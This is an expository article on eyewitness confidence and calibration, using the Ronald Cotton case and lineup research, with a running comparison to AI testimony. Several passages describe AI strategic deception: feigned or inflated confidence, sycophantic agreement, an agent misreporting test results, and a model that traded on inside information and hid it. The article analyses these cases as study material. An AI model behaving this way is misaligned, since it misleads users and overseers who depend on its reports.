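# Eyewitness confidence and the risk of strategically confident AI testimony

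## What counts as confident testimony, from a witness or an AI system

Eyewitness confidence is how sure a witness says or shows they are that an identification, or some other memory of a crime, is right. Jurors rely on it heavily, and psychologists have spent about fifty years working out when jurors should. The answer depends a good deal on when and how the witness is asked. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems raise a similar question, because people rely on their statements too, and a system may state a confidence for the effect it will have on the listener. In both cases, confidence means how sure a speaker says or shows they are that a statement is true.

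### The identification of Ronald Cotton

In July 1984 a man broke into the apartment of Jennifer Thompson, a 22-year-old in Burlington, North Carolina, and raped her at knifepoint. A few days later a detective showed her a lineup of six photographs. Most American lineups use photographs, as this one did. In a properly built lineup, one person is the suspect and the others are fillers, people known to be innocent who resemble the suspect. American police usually use five fillers, according to *The new science of eyewitness memory* (Gronlund and Benjamin, 2018). A witness who is guessing will probably pick a filler, and the police will know that the choice was wrong.

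Thompson's photo lineup lacked this protection. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, report that every man in it was a suspect, so she would have identified a suspect whichever photo she chose. She hesitated for nearly five minutes, then said of Cotton's photo, "I think this is the guy."

Her doubt was gone by the end of the conversation. According to The Appeal's *How Witness Identifications Send Innocent People to Prison*, which draws on her memoir, the detective repeated the word "think" back to her as a question, and she answered that it was him. The detective asked if she was sure, and she said she was positive. When she asked how she had done, the detective told her she had done great. In *Jennifer Thompson*, an interview for the American documentary series Frontline, she remembered the police adding that they had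 thought this might be the one.

A live lineup followed, this time with Cotton as the only suspect. The detective later told PBS that Thompson wavered again, between Cotton and a volunteer standing at number four. She settled on Cotton as the man who looked most like her attacker. The police then told her that he was the man she had picked from the photographs, and she felt "a huge amount of relief". Cotton was the only person to appear in both lineups, so she may have recognised him from the photograph rather than from the attack. His lawyer wanted a memory expert to explain this to the jury, but the judge refused.

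At the trial in January 1985, Thompson no longer hesitated. The lawyer Philip Moseley recalls in Frontline's *Philip Moseley* that people who listened to her could tell she believed what she was saying, and were inclined to believe it too. The Marshall Project's *Eyewitness Testimony Is Unreliable… Or Is It?* (2015) notes that the jury did not know how unsure she had been at the start. The jury's other evidence was a flashlight like the attacker's, foam that resembled the lining of Cotton's shoes, and an alibi that had changed between tellings. No blood, hair or semen connected Cotton to Thompson's case. The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to life plus 50 years.

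The state supreme court ordered a new trial because the first jury should have heard that a second woman, attacked the same night, had picked out somebody else. At the retrial in 1987, the defence brought in Bobby Poole, a convicted rapist who had reportedly told other prisoners that he had committed the crimes. With the jury out of the room, Thompson sat about fifteen feet from Poole and said he was not her attacker. The second jury convicted Cotton of both rapes. In 1995, DNA from the second woman's case excluded Cotton and matched Poole, who pleaded guilty to both attacks. Cotton had served ten and a half years, according to *Ronald Cotton*, a case history by the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people.

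Thompson had little confidence in her identification at the photo lineup, but in court she was about as confident as a witness can be about the same face. Nothing in between had given her a better look at the man who attacked her. This rise in a witness's confidence after the identification, without any improvement in memory, is called confidence inflation. It can also change how confident the witness remembers having been. Wixted and Wells quote an article Thompson wrote in 2000, in which she recalled having been completely confident when she looked at the photographs. She was not lying, but a witness asked at trial how sure she was at the identification will not reliably repeat the answer she gave then, so someone has to have written it down at the time.

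Researchers attach great importance to pristine conditions, which require that a witness's first lineup be fair and free of outside influence. Wixted and Wells ask for one suspect among at least five fillers, a suspect who does not stand out, a warning that the offender may be absent, an administrator who does not know which person is the suspect, and an immediate statement of confidence. Thompson remembers getting the warning, but the photo lineup had no fillers, and the officers who ran it let her know what they thought of her choice.

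Wixted and Wells conclude that the legal system made the key mistake, by ignoring the witness's low first confidence and relying on what she said at trial. That seems right, but "first" has to mean before anybody has reacted to her choice. An officer who wrote down her confidence two questions later in the same conversation would have written "positive".

Researchers also have to decide which choices to count. When a witness picks a filler, the police immediately know it is an error, and the filler normally faces no charge. A suspect who is picked may be charged, so the useful figure for a juror is suspect-identification accuracy, which is the share of suspect identifications in which the suspect was guilty.

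### Calibration, and telling right answers from wrong ones

Confidence can be a good guide in two ways, and a speaker can manage one without the other.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of statements that are right. If a well-calibrated speaker makes many statements with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. Overconfidence is stated confidence that is higher than accuracy, whatever the reason. People and language models (AI systems that generate text) both tend to be overconfident, according to *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025).

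Confidence is diagnostic when a speaker is more confident in correct statements than in incorrect ones. Psychologists call this property metacognitive sensitivity, and *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) reviews ways to quantify it.

Suppose two speakers each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first says "70% sure" every time. She is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of those answers are right, but her stated confidence doesn't help a listener find the 30 wrong ones. The second says "99% sure" on every right answer and "90% sure" on every wrong one. He is very poorly calibrated, because his stated confidence averages about 96% while his accuracy is 70%, and none of the answers he gave at 90% are right. Yet a listener who knew his habits could correctly sort all 100 answers into right and wrong.

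Real speakers fall somewhere between these two. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a language model whose confidence is well calibrated but only moderately diagnostic. The model could cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but it would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers as well.

Stated confidence is easier to check in an AI model than in an eyewitness. A juror usually hears one identification from one stranger and has no way to learn how often that stranger is right when "90% sure." Researchers can measure this for an AI model by asking it thousands of questions with known answers. The results are informative provided that the model behaves in use as it did in the test.

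Diagnostic confidence also does little good if the listener misuses it. Much of the research on listeners uses mock jurors, who judge a simulated case. When a court adds a safeguard, such as a warning from the judge or testimony from a memory expert, mock jurors may respond with what this research calls sensitivity, trusting good evidence more than bad, or with scepticism, trusting all of it less. A juror shows sensitivity by giving Thompson's certainty less weight on learning that she began with "I think". A sceptical juror might respond to the same safeguard by deciding that eyewitnesses are unreliable, and will then also disbelieve an accurate witness who was sure from the start.

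### Three kinds of speaker

An honest, confident witness may be right or, like Thompson, wrong. A speaker uses strategic confidence when they choose how confident to sound for the effect on the listener, rather than to report what they believe. That confidence may be high or low, since feigned doubt can be useful too. The statement may also be true, as when a speaker swears to a fact they only half-believe.

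Eyewitness research is overwhelmingly about honest witnesses. Wixted and Wells write that nobody doubts the good faith of the large majority of witnesses whose mistakes DNA later exposed, and they explicitly assume the witness is honest when they explain how to interpret low initial confidence. Courts do encounter dishonest witnesses, or think they do. Moseley believed the jury thought Cotton's relatives, who gave him his alibi, were protecting him. Cotton was innocent, but the jury trusted a confident witness who was mistaken.

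The honesty assumption matters because of what makes confidence informative. On the theory that Gronlund and Benjamin defend, each face in a lineup matches the witness's memory more or less strongly. The culprit's face matches more strongly on average than an innocent person's, but the two ranges overlap, which is why honest witnesses make mistakes. If the witness's confidence follows the strength of the match, it carries information about guilt. A strategic speaker's confidence depends instead on what the speaker expects the listener to do, so the findings about honest witnesses don't apply to it.

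Pristine lineup conditions would not obviously prevent strategic confidence. They keep other people from contaminating a witness's confidence, but a speaker who has already decided how confident to sound will sound just as confident at the first interview as at trial. Some safeguards, such as lineup fillers, still help, because a bluffer who doesn't know whom the police suspect will pick a filler as often as any other guesser. Applying lineup research to strategic speakers therefore requires a separate argument for each safeguard.

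It is harder to tell which kind of speaker an AI system is. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a language model telling a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The model could produce the same words for any of three reasons. It may lack good information and have produced a plausible sentence. It may have mixed evidence available but agree with the user's apparent view because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged.

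Shi and colleagues reserve the term strategic deception for the last case, and ask for evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the listener as a way to advance it, and selects its output on that basis. The ignorant model resembles an honest witness who is wrong. The agreeable model is harder to classify because its assurance comes from the effect it had on listeners during training, and the model need not be choosing anything when it answers. Shi and colleagues place most such behaviour closer to ignorance than to strategic deception for now, but allow that a more capable system might flatter on purpose.

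"What the speaker believes" is also an imprecise phrase when applied to a machine, but researchers can ask a model for two reports where people usually ask for one. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reported belief, which is the model's stated likelihood that its answer is true, from commitment, which is how firmly it claims it could defend the answer if challenged. The two normally agree when a speaker is sincere but can differ when the speaker is deceptive.

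### Where AI output works as testimony

AI testimony is a statement by an AI system that someone relies on as a report of fact or opinion, in or out of court. This deliberately broad definition covers most of what people ask these systems for, but excludes text such as poems and draft contracts.

The narrowest setting is a courtroom, where one side offers an AI system's output as evidence, such as a program's conclusion that two recordings contain the same voice, with a percentage attached. The listener is a judge or jury. An opponent has a motive to attack the output and some chance to do so, and the court can apply rules of evidence, including rules now proposed specifically for machine output. Thompson's assurance came across in her bearing as well as her words, but a program has no face for the judge or jury to watch. Its output conveys confidence through a number, through wording, or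 by leaving out uncertainty. Shi and colleagues count concealing uncertainty to appear reliable as a distinct form of deception.

Advice to a user is far more common. The person asking about the supplement has to act as judge, jury and opposing lawyer, usually in a few seconds and often on an unfamiliar subject. Because no one else hears the answer, the user may be the only person who could notice that the model sounded unsure at first and certain after a follow-up question, and may well see the change as progress.

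An AI system also gives testimony about itself. An agent, a system that carries out a long task in many steps with little supervision, might finish a piece of software and report that it ran the tests and they all passed, or answer a question about whether it went outside its instructions. The reader may have no other account of what happened, and checking the report properly can take as long as the work did. The cases of strategic deception documented by Shi and colleagues include a model that traded on inside information and then covered it up. Unlike an ordinary eyewitness, a system reporting on its own conduct may be pursuing an objective that an accurate report would undermine. Thompson wanted her attacker in prison and had nothing to gain from naming the wrong man.

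## Why listeners trust confidence, and when a speaker gains by faking it

Thompson's hesitation over the photographs was good evidence about her memory, but no one used it. Signal detection theory explains why her hesitation was informative. The theory is a general account of decisions based on noisy evidence, and psychologists have applied it to perception and memory for decades.

### How memory produces confidence

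The simplest case is a showup, in which the witness sees one person and says whether he is the culprit. She says yes if the match between his face and her memory exceeds a threshold, or criterion. To account for confidence, the theory only adds stricter criteria. According to *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability*, the confidence a witness states corresponds to the highest criterion that the match exceeds.

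Gronlund and Benjamin work through a hypothetical case with three criteria. Guilty suspects' faces match the witness's memory better on average than innocent suspects' faces do, so they make up nearly all of the very strong matches and a smaller majority of the weak ones.

| Stated confidence | Guilty suspects identified | Innocent suspects identified | Identifications that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
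| High | 48% | 2% | 96% |
| Medium | 12% | 2% | 86% |
| Low | 22% | 10% | 69% |

A strong match thus makes witnesses both more accurate and more confident. The last column assumes that the police show witnesses as many guilty suspects as innocent ones. If three suspects in four were innocent, the same witnesses would be right 89% of the time at high confidence and only 42% at low confidence.

The theory separates the quality of a memory from the witness's willingness to act on it. Quality means discriminability, the distance between the average match for guilty faces and the average for innocent ones. Willingness depends on where the witness sets her criterion, which she can change. Gronlund and Benjamin compare three groups of students who know the same amount and take the same true-false exam, but lose 10, 5 or 1 points per error, depending on their group. Students who lose 10 points answer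 only when nearly certain, while those who lose 1 point take chances. A listener who didn't know about the penalties would conclude that the 10-point group knew more.

Witnesses' criteria can also shift with viewing conditions. A witness who saw the culprit from far away has a weaker memory. If she requires a correspondingly better match before claiming certainty, she will be certain less often but, when certain, about as accurate as a witness who stood closer. Gronlund and Benjamin report that this version of the theory fits data from an experiment that varied the witness's distance. Adjusting criteria this way is hard, though, because, as *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* points out, even adults often have an imperfect idea of how viewing conditions affect accuracy.

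A witness also has no direct access to the strength of the match. In two studies of memory for photographs and other material, *Does the Experience of Remembering Differentially Influence the Factual Accuracy of Recognition* found that vivid remembering raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. In the first study, confidence and accuracy were unrelated overall when people did not have the experience of remembering. An honest witness reports a feeling that usually accompanies being right, but she can also have that feeling when she is wrong.

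### The confidence heuristic

A listener has even less information than the witness, and often relies on the confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that treats a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. J. P. Thomas and R. G. McFadyen proposed it in 1995 as pure theory. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) describes the theory's two assumptions: people express confidence in proportion to how good their information is, and listeners find confident statements more persuasive than tentative ones. Thomas and McFadyen proved that when two people want the same outcome and one knows more about how to reach it, these habits lead them to the best joint decision. For example, if two friends are choosing a restaurant and one has heard good reports of a particular place, the other does well to go along with her.

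The proof depends on the speaker and listener sharing an interest. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last five more years. The dealer probably knows more than the customer, but the customer has good reason to discount the dealer's confidence.

Pulford and colleagues also ran the first experiments to test both whether knowledge makes people more confident and whether that confidence persuades others. In the first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to find a suspect among nine photographs. One partner had a good computer-made likeness of the suspect and the other had a poor one. They could talk but could not see each other's likeness, and they earned money for good decisions. Both partners chose the suspect in about 61% of trials. Two more experiments replaced the faces with a simple choice between two shapes, and the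 success rate rose to about 85%. Faces gave the pairs more to discuss, such as a mouth or a hairstyle, and the researchers think this made them rely less on confidence.

The third experiment is directly relevant to written testimony because pairs who exchanged text messages did about as well as pairs who sat face to face. People can therefore use the heuristic without hearing a steady voice or seeing a firm look. The most useful cue was who proposed an answer first, which was the better-informed partner in 73% of trials. Going first also persuaded people when the speaker's evidence was weak, and among weakly informed speakers, the more dominant and less open-minded won their partners over more often.

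Listeners apply the rule to advisers as well as partners. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident one. In the third, his confidence also raised their estimate of how many calls he had got right. Stone said that people make this inference "even when that is not the case", according to a Wake Forest University press release, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), which also reported that two thirds of the participants would have hired the overconfident adviser.

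Some listeners draw the opposite inference. Reflective thinkers in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, presumably because an expert would know how uncertain the subject is. The effect disappeared when other cues suggested the outcome was predictable. Price and Stone's third experiment had given tentative evidence that people who enjoy thinking were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. That seems to conflict with this result, although enjoying thinking and stopping to reflect are different traits.

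### When words cost nothing

The used-car dealer's claims are what economists call cheap talk, communication that does not in itself make the speaker better or worse off. Farrell and Rabin explain it in *Cheap Talk* (1996) with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The company, Rayco, considers the two equally likely. It wants an able person in its demanding job and a less able person in its undemanding one. Suppose Sally wants the same, because the wrong job would bore or overwhelm her. Then she will tell the truth, and Rayco can believe her even though nobody enforces honesty.

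Now suppose the demanding job pays so much better that Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will claim high ability in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. With the payoffs Farrell and Rabin assign, Rayco then does best to put every applicant in the undemanding job. An able Sally loses most, because Rayco can't tell her true claim from a false one.

*Lecture 4*, a set of MIT teaching slides (Wolitzky, 2024), gives a more general result. If the listener has two possible actions and the speaker always wants the same one, cheap talk conveys nothing in any equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by abandoning). A witness who wanted a conviction regardless of guilt would be such a speaker.

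Many speakers want to exaggerate only somewhat. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such a speaker can still convey rough categories, and that communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. Their model applies naturally to confidence. Suppose a speaker's true chance of being right is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and the speaker wants the listener to believe a figure 10 points too high. The listener wants the true figure, and each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the listener's belief and the figure that side wants. Exact percentages cannot work here, because if the listener subtracted 10 points, the speaker would start adding 20.

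A speaker can communicate credibly with two vague words. Under the formula in Wolitzky's slides, the speaker says "unsure" below 30% and "sure" above it, and the listener takes these to mean 15% and 65% on average. A speaker at exactly 30% would like the listener to think 40%, which is 25 points from either meaning, and so has no reason to prefer one word. Every other speaker does best by following this rule. If speakers wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the listener couldn't trust even these two words.

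Wolitzky's slides also describe a seller who always wants a sale but still gives buyers useful information. The seller has two products, and a buyer will take at most one. By saying which is better, the seller raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and the buyer gains too. The seller doesn't care which product sells, so has no reason to lie about which is better. By the same reasoning, a speaker who overstates every claim might still be fairly reliable about which claim is stronger. However, a small commission on one product could determine which one the seller recommends.

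### When inflating confidence pays

Suppose a speaker makes 60 statements with high confidence, of which 57 are right, and 40 with low confidence, of which 13 are right. A listener who acts only on the confident statements is right 95% of the time. If the speaker instead states all 100 with high confidence, only 70% of the confident statements are right, and a listener who still acts on all of them acts on 30 false statements instead of 3.

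A wary listener could treat every confident statement as 70% likely to be right, but this penalises honest speakers. Suppose half the speakers inflate in this way and half report honestly, and the listener cannot tell them apart. Across the two groups, 127 of every 160 confident statements are right, or 79%. Honest speakers' confident statements are still right 95% of the time, but the listener now has reason to trust them less than that.

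Whether inflating pays depends on the chance of getting caught. Let G be the speaker's gain from being believed, p the probability that the statement is right, d the chance that someone discovers an error, and L the loss if they do. The loss arises only if the statement is wrong and someone finds out, so inflating pays when

G > (1 − p) × d × L

With p = 0.7, G = 1 and L = 5, the speaker gains by inflating confidence if one error in five comes to light, because the expected loss is only 0.3 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.3. The expected loss rises to 1.2, more than the gain, if four errors in five come to light. The speaker breaks even when two errors in three come to light.

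This kind of deterrent works poorly against speakers who are usually right. With the same G and L, a speaker whose statement has more than an 80% chance of being true gains by claiming certainty even if every error is discovered. Someone who is 85% sure but claims to be 100% sure will probably be right, leaving no error to discover. Catching mistakes therefore deters the worst bluffs but not much of the milder exaggeration.

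Cross-examination can raise d in the formula, and a penalty for perjury raises L. An AI system does not fear embarrassment or prison as a human witness might, so L can deter it only if its training or objectives make it respond to the consequences of an exposed error.

Most formal theory assumes either that speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, or that they can lie with no downside, according to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. It has avoided the intermediate case, in which speakers can lie but lying has a downside. David, Condon and colleagues (2011), in *Receivers Limit the Prevalence of Deception in Humans*, studied footballers who fake fouls and found less faking where the player stood to lose more by it. Their results also suggested that referees who can spot a fake help to limit faking.

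But when lying carries almost no risk, people lie less than the formula predicts. In *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025) gave 55 pairs of students a shape-matching task in which the partners' interests conflicted. Each partner earned 30 if both were right, but if only one was right, that partner earned 60 and the other got 10 or nothing. The students got no feedback on their answers, so a liar was unlikely to be exposed. Even so, the better-informed partner opened with the truth in 63% of trials and with a lie in only 6%. Those who kept up the lie and wrote down the right answer themselves earned about 54 on average, compared with 36 for those who opened honestly. The real stakes were low, since only two students, drawn by lottery, received any money.

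In the other 31% of trials, the better-informed partner let the other propose an answer first. Pulford and colleagues interpret this as feigned doubt and conclude that players tried to deceive in roughly a third of trials. That estimate is probably too high, because the better-informed partner also let the other go first about 27% of the time in the 2018 shape task, where nobody could profit from holding back. Most of those who held back in 2025 then gave the right answer, and they earned hardly more than those who opened honestly. Players clearly lied, either at once or after a delay, in about 9% of trials.

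The conflict still hurt some honest pairs. When the better-informed partner opened with the truth, the other wrote down the wrong answer a fifth of the time. Pulford and colleagues attribute these errors to mistrust.

### A score that rewards honest confidence

If speakers are punished only for exposed errors, one who is 85% sure can still claim 100%. A scoring rule can fix this by scoring the stated probability itself over many statements. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. It subtracts the stated probability from 1 if the statement was right or from 0 if it was wrong, squares the result, and averages the squares over all statements. Lower scores are better.

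Suppose a speaker's true chance of being right is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 costs 0.3² = 0.09 when the statement is right and 0.7² = 0.49 when it is wrong, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 1 costs nothing when right and 1 when wrong, for an expected loss of 0.30. In general, a speaker who reports r when the truth is p expects to lose

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The speaker's report doesn't affect the first term. The second is zero only when r equals p, so the speaker does best by reporting honestly. This result depends on squaring the difference between the report and the outcome. If the penalty were the plain difference, a speaker whose true confidence was 0.7 would face an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but 0.30 for reporting 1, and would do best to exaggerate.

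The score also rewards a speaker for separating strong statements from weak ones. For the 100 statements in the earlier example, three ways of reporting give these results:

| Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 95% on the 60 stronger statements, 32.5% on the 40 weaker | 0.12 |
| 70% on all 100 | 0.21 |
| 95% on all 100 | 0.27 |

A single score mixes calibration with diagnostic value. The speaker who said "99% sure" when right and "90% sure" when wrong would score 0.24, worse than the one who said "70% sure" every time.

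The scoring rule works only if somebody learns whether each statement was true and the score influences what the speaker says. Courts can rarely arrange either condition for an eyewitness, but developers can arrange both for a language model by training it on the score, at least on questions with known answers. Even then, overstating confidence by 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected loss, so a speaker who also gains from being believed will still exaggerate a little.

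### What theory leaves open

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows how far the speaker would like to exaggerate, but a juror has to guess at a witness's motives, and someone using a chatbot may not suspect that it has an objective. Farrell and Rabin think people start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe what was said. Only experiments can show how often jurors and users ask that question, or how they use the answer.

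We also can't determine from theory whether a given AI system's confidence responds to incentives. Shi and colleagues describe a way to test this by changing what the system stands to gain from deception and comparing its behaviour. If its stated confidence rises with the reward while its accuracy stays the same, strategic confidence becomes a plausible explanation. Other explanations would still be possible, since the exam students also changed their answers when the penalties changed, even though they weren't lying.

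## Laboratory lineups: when a witness's confidence tracks accuracy

Signal detection theory predicts that honest witnesses who feel sure will usually be correct. This prediction is hard to test with police files, because detectives seldom have proof of who committed a crime. Psychologists therefore test it with staged crimes, where they know who the culprit is.

### How a mock-crime experiment works

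Participants watch a staged crime, such as a purse-snatching or a robbery at a cash machine, usually on video. After a delay of minutes to months, each looks at a lineup. Some see the culprit among five or seven lookalikes, called fillers. Others see the same fillers with another lookalike in the culprit's place, as happens when the police suspect an innocent person. Participants pick someone or say the culprit isn't there, and then rate their confidence.

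Laboratory witnesses have an easier task than real ones. In a test of the *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*, a 2025 collection of crime videos and mugshots for lineup research, participants knew before each video started that they would have to recognise the person in it. Thompson had no such warning, although she was probably paying closer attention than they were.

The most serious error is picking an innocent suspect. These errors are hard to count in the laboratory because researchers know who the culprit is, so nobody in a culprit-absent lineup is really a suspect. Some researchers treat the person who replaced the culprit as the innocent suspect. Others estimate the number of errors by dividing the total picks from culprit-absent lineups by the number of people in each lineup. This works only if the lineup is fair, meaning that a mistaken witness is no more likely to pick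 the suspect than any filler.

### From correlation to suspect-identification accuracy

Early researchers scored each decision as right or wrong and correlated the scores with confidence. The correlation coefficient is 0 when confidence and accuracy are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. Wixted and Wells report that the values generally fell between 0 and .20, which made confidence look almost worthless as a guide to accuracy.

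Those figures combined witnesses who picked someone with witnesses who rejected the lineup. Confidence is a weaker guide to accuracy for rejections, and a witness who picks nobody will not be identifying a defendant in court. Sporer, Penrod, Read and Cutler reviewed 30 experiments in 1995, separated the two groups, and found a correlation of .41 between confidence and accuracy among witnesses who had picked someone. Later authors still cited their review as proof that the relation was weak.

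In 1996 Juslin, Olsson and Winman pointed out that the correlation between confidence and accuracy can be low even when calibration is perfect. Suppose half the witnesses say they are 60% sure, the other half say 80%, and each group is right exactly that often. The correlation is .22. If the two halves say 40% and 100% instead, and are again right exactly that often, it rises to .65. Both sets of witnesses are perfectly calibrated and right 70% of the time overall. The coefficient is higher for the second set because confidence varies more widely there, so a juror can't use it to judge how likely a witness who says "80%" is to be right.

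Calibration studies come closer to what the juror needs. Researchers group the witnesses who picked someone by stated confidence and work out how many in each group were right. At a given level of confidence, let G be the number who picked the guilty suspect and F the number who picked anyone from a culprit-absent lineup. Then

calibration accuracy = G / (G + F)

Some researchers also count filler picks from lineups that did contain the culprit, which makes little difference. Brewer and Wells used this method in 2006 with a video of a thief and a waiter. Witnesses who reported 0 to 20% confidence were right 26.6% of the time, and those who reported 90 to 100% were right 84.9% of the time. The correlations between confidence and accuracy in the same data were only .32 for the thief and .36 for the waiter.

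On these figures the surest witnesses were still somewhat overconfident. But most of the errors in F are picks of fillers, which never become evidence against a defendant. In 2015 Mickes proposed leaving fillers out and counting only suspects. If I is the number of witnesses who picked the innocent suspect,

suspect-identification accuracy = G / (G + I)

When the researchers have not given anyone the role of innocent suspect, they estimate I as F divided by the size of the lineup.

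Suppose researchers show witnesses six-person lineups, half of which include the culprit. Among highly confident witnesses, 90 pick the culprit and 30 pick someone from a lineup without the culprit. If the lineups are fair, about 5 of those 30 pick the innocent suspect.

| What the researcher calculates | Calculation | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration accuracy | 90 / (90 + 30) | 75% |
| Suspect-identification accuracy | 90 / (90 + 5) | 95% |
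| The same, if only a quarter of lineups hold the guilty person | 90 / (90 + 15) | 86% |
| The same, if half hold the guilty person but an unfair lineup sends 20 of the 30 errors to the suspect | 90 / (90 + 20) | 82% |
| The same, with the unfair lineup and only a quarter holding the guilty person | 90 / (90 + 60) | 60% |

The witnesses' memories are equally good in every row. Accuracy rises from 75% to 95% because 25 of the 30 wrong picks are of fillers, and it falls again when fewer are. The witnesses don't know which person is the suspect, so one who says "75% sure" is perfectly calibrated, even though a juror who learns that she picked the suspect can be 95% sure.

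The same calculation can be done with odds. In the fair lineup, confident witnesses pick a guilty suspect 18 times as often as an innocent one, so a confident pick multiplies the odds of guilt by 18. Even odds become 18 to 1, a 95% chance of guilt, and odds of 1 to 3 become 6 to 1, an 86% chance. In the unfair lineup, a confident pick multiplies the odds by only 4.5.

### What the pooled experiments found

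Wixted and Wells recalculated the results of older experiments in this way. They asked Sporer and his co-authors for the data behind the 1995 review, but only three of the 30 data sets survived. The average correlation in those three was .37, a little below the figure for the whole review. Suspect-identification accuracy averaged 61.4% at the lowest level of confidence and 97.0% at the highest.

They then collected 20 later studies of adults who saw lineups designed to be fair and gave their confidence within five minutes of choosing. Fifteen of these used a scale from 0 to 100%. Witnesses who were 90 to 100% confident were right about the suspect 97.1% of the time on average, and no study's figure was below 94.2%. Witnesses who were 0 to 20% confident were right 63.7% of the time, with individual studies ranging from 37.5% to 83.3%. Witnesses who picked faces at random would have been right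 50% of the time, so the least confident witnesses did only 13.7 percentage points better than chance.

Dividing by lineup size is a weak point of the reanalysis. Few of the studies reported how often witnesses picked each face in the culprit-absent lineups, so Wixted and Wells usually had to assume that the innocent suspect received an average share of the picks. In any one experiment, the innocent suspect may have looked more or less like the culprit than the fillers did. The resulting errors should roughly cancel out over many studies if researchers chose the innocent suspects and the fillers by the same rule. The large gap in accuracy between sure and unsure witnesses is therefore much more certain than the exact figure of 97.1%.

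*The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* (2023) reports that the relation also appears outside the usual American and British formats. The people who ran the lineups also rated how sure they were that the witness was right. Among witnesses who picked someone, these ratings correlated with accuracy at .30, so an onlooker's judgment gave some information about a witness's accuracy, but not much.

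Most of these experiments put the culprit in half the lineups, but the share in police lineups may be higher or lower. Wixted and Wells used data from the fair lineups in an experiment by Wetmore and colleagues to calculate that highly confident witnesses would stay above 90% accuracy until the share of lineups with a guilty suspect fell below 35%. The share estimated for the Houston police is about 35%. At that share, low-confidence witnesses would be only 63% accurate. Detectives can raise the share by requiring some evidence against a person before putting him in a lineup.

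The share of guilty people changes again between the lineup and the courtroom. Wixted and Wells imagine 10,000 confident identifications, of which 2% are wrong. If all 200 innocent suspects insisted on a trial and 97% of the 9,800 guilty ones pleaded guilty, juries would see 294 guilty defendants and 200 innocent ones, and the confident identification would be right in only 60% of those cases. With other assumptions about who pleads guilty and whom prosecutors charge, they get 96%, so the 60% figure warns of a possible outcome and is not an estimate.

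Witnesses who don't pick the suspect also provide evidence. A witness is more likely to pick a filler or reject the lineup when the suspect is innocent, so either response counts somewhat in the suspect's favour. A confident rejection counts for more than a hesitant one. Police departments lose this evidence if they record only identifications of the suspect. In a 2012 survey, 37% of American agencies said they wrote no report when the witness failed to pick the suspect.

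### The pristine conditions and the errors they prevent

Wixted and Wells limit their conclusion to lineups that meet the five pristine conditions, each of which prevents a different kind of error.

The lineup must contain only one suspect, so that a guess will usually land on a filler, which was impossible in Thompson's photo lineup.

The suspect must not stand out in the lineup. Researchers can check this by giving the witness's description to people who never saw the crime and asking them to pick out the suspect. In a fair six-person lineup, they should succeed about one time in six. When the police find a suspect through a sketch or a camera image, the fillers need to resemble that sketch or image as well as match the description. Michael McAlister, for example, became a suspect because he resembled a composite sketch that the victim had helped to make. He spent 29 years in prison for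 a sexual assault committed by a man who looked strikingly like him.

In experiments, highly confident witnesses were less accurate when the lineup was unfair. Wetmore and colleagues tested people either straight after a mock-crime video or 48 hours later. At the top of a seven-point confidence scale, suspect identifications were 100% right in fair lineups and 80% right in biased ones. In 2016 Colloff, Wade and Strange used culprits with a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. Highly confident witnesses were right about 66% of the time when only the suspect had the feature, and about 86% of the time when everyone in the lineup had it or the researchers covered it up on every face. Wixted and Wells could find no obvious reason why the 86% figure was not closer to 95%, so a fair lineup does not guarantee the usual accuracy.

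This is partly because witnesses compare the faces with one another. Adding people to a lineup who look nothing like the culprit makes witnesses more confident when they pick an innocent person who does resemble him, which researchers call the dud effect. The innocent person's face now looks much closer to their memory than the other faces do, even though it matches no better than before.

The witness must be warned that the culprit may not be in the lineup. Otherwise she may feel she has failed if she chooses nobody. An officer can undo the warning by telling her beforehand that the police have caught the man and need her to pick him out. The warning may matter less than its place on the list suggests. According to *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message* (Mickes, Clark and Gronlund, 2017), it makes witnesses less willing to choose but has little effect on the accuracy of their choices.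 In one experiment, 93% of suspect identifications were correct with or without the warning.

The person running the lineup must not know who the suspect is. This rule, which researchers call double-blind testing, guards against influence that neither the administrator nor the witness notices. In 2001 Garrioch and Brimacombe led some lineup administrators to believe that the culprit was in a particular position, although he was never in the lineup. Witnesses who picked the person in that position were much more confident than witnesses whose administrators had no such belief. The administrators had instructions to stick to a neutral script. Afterwards all of them said they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses said they had received none.

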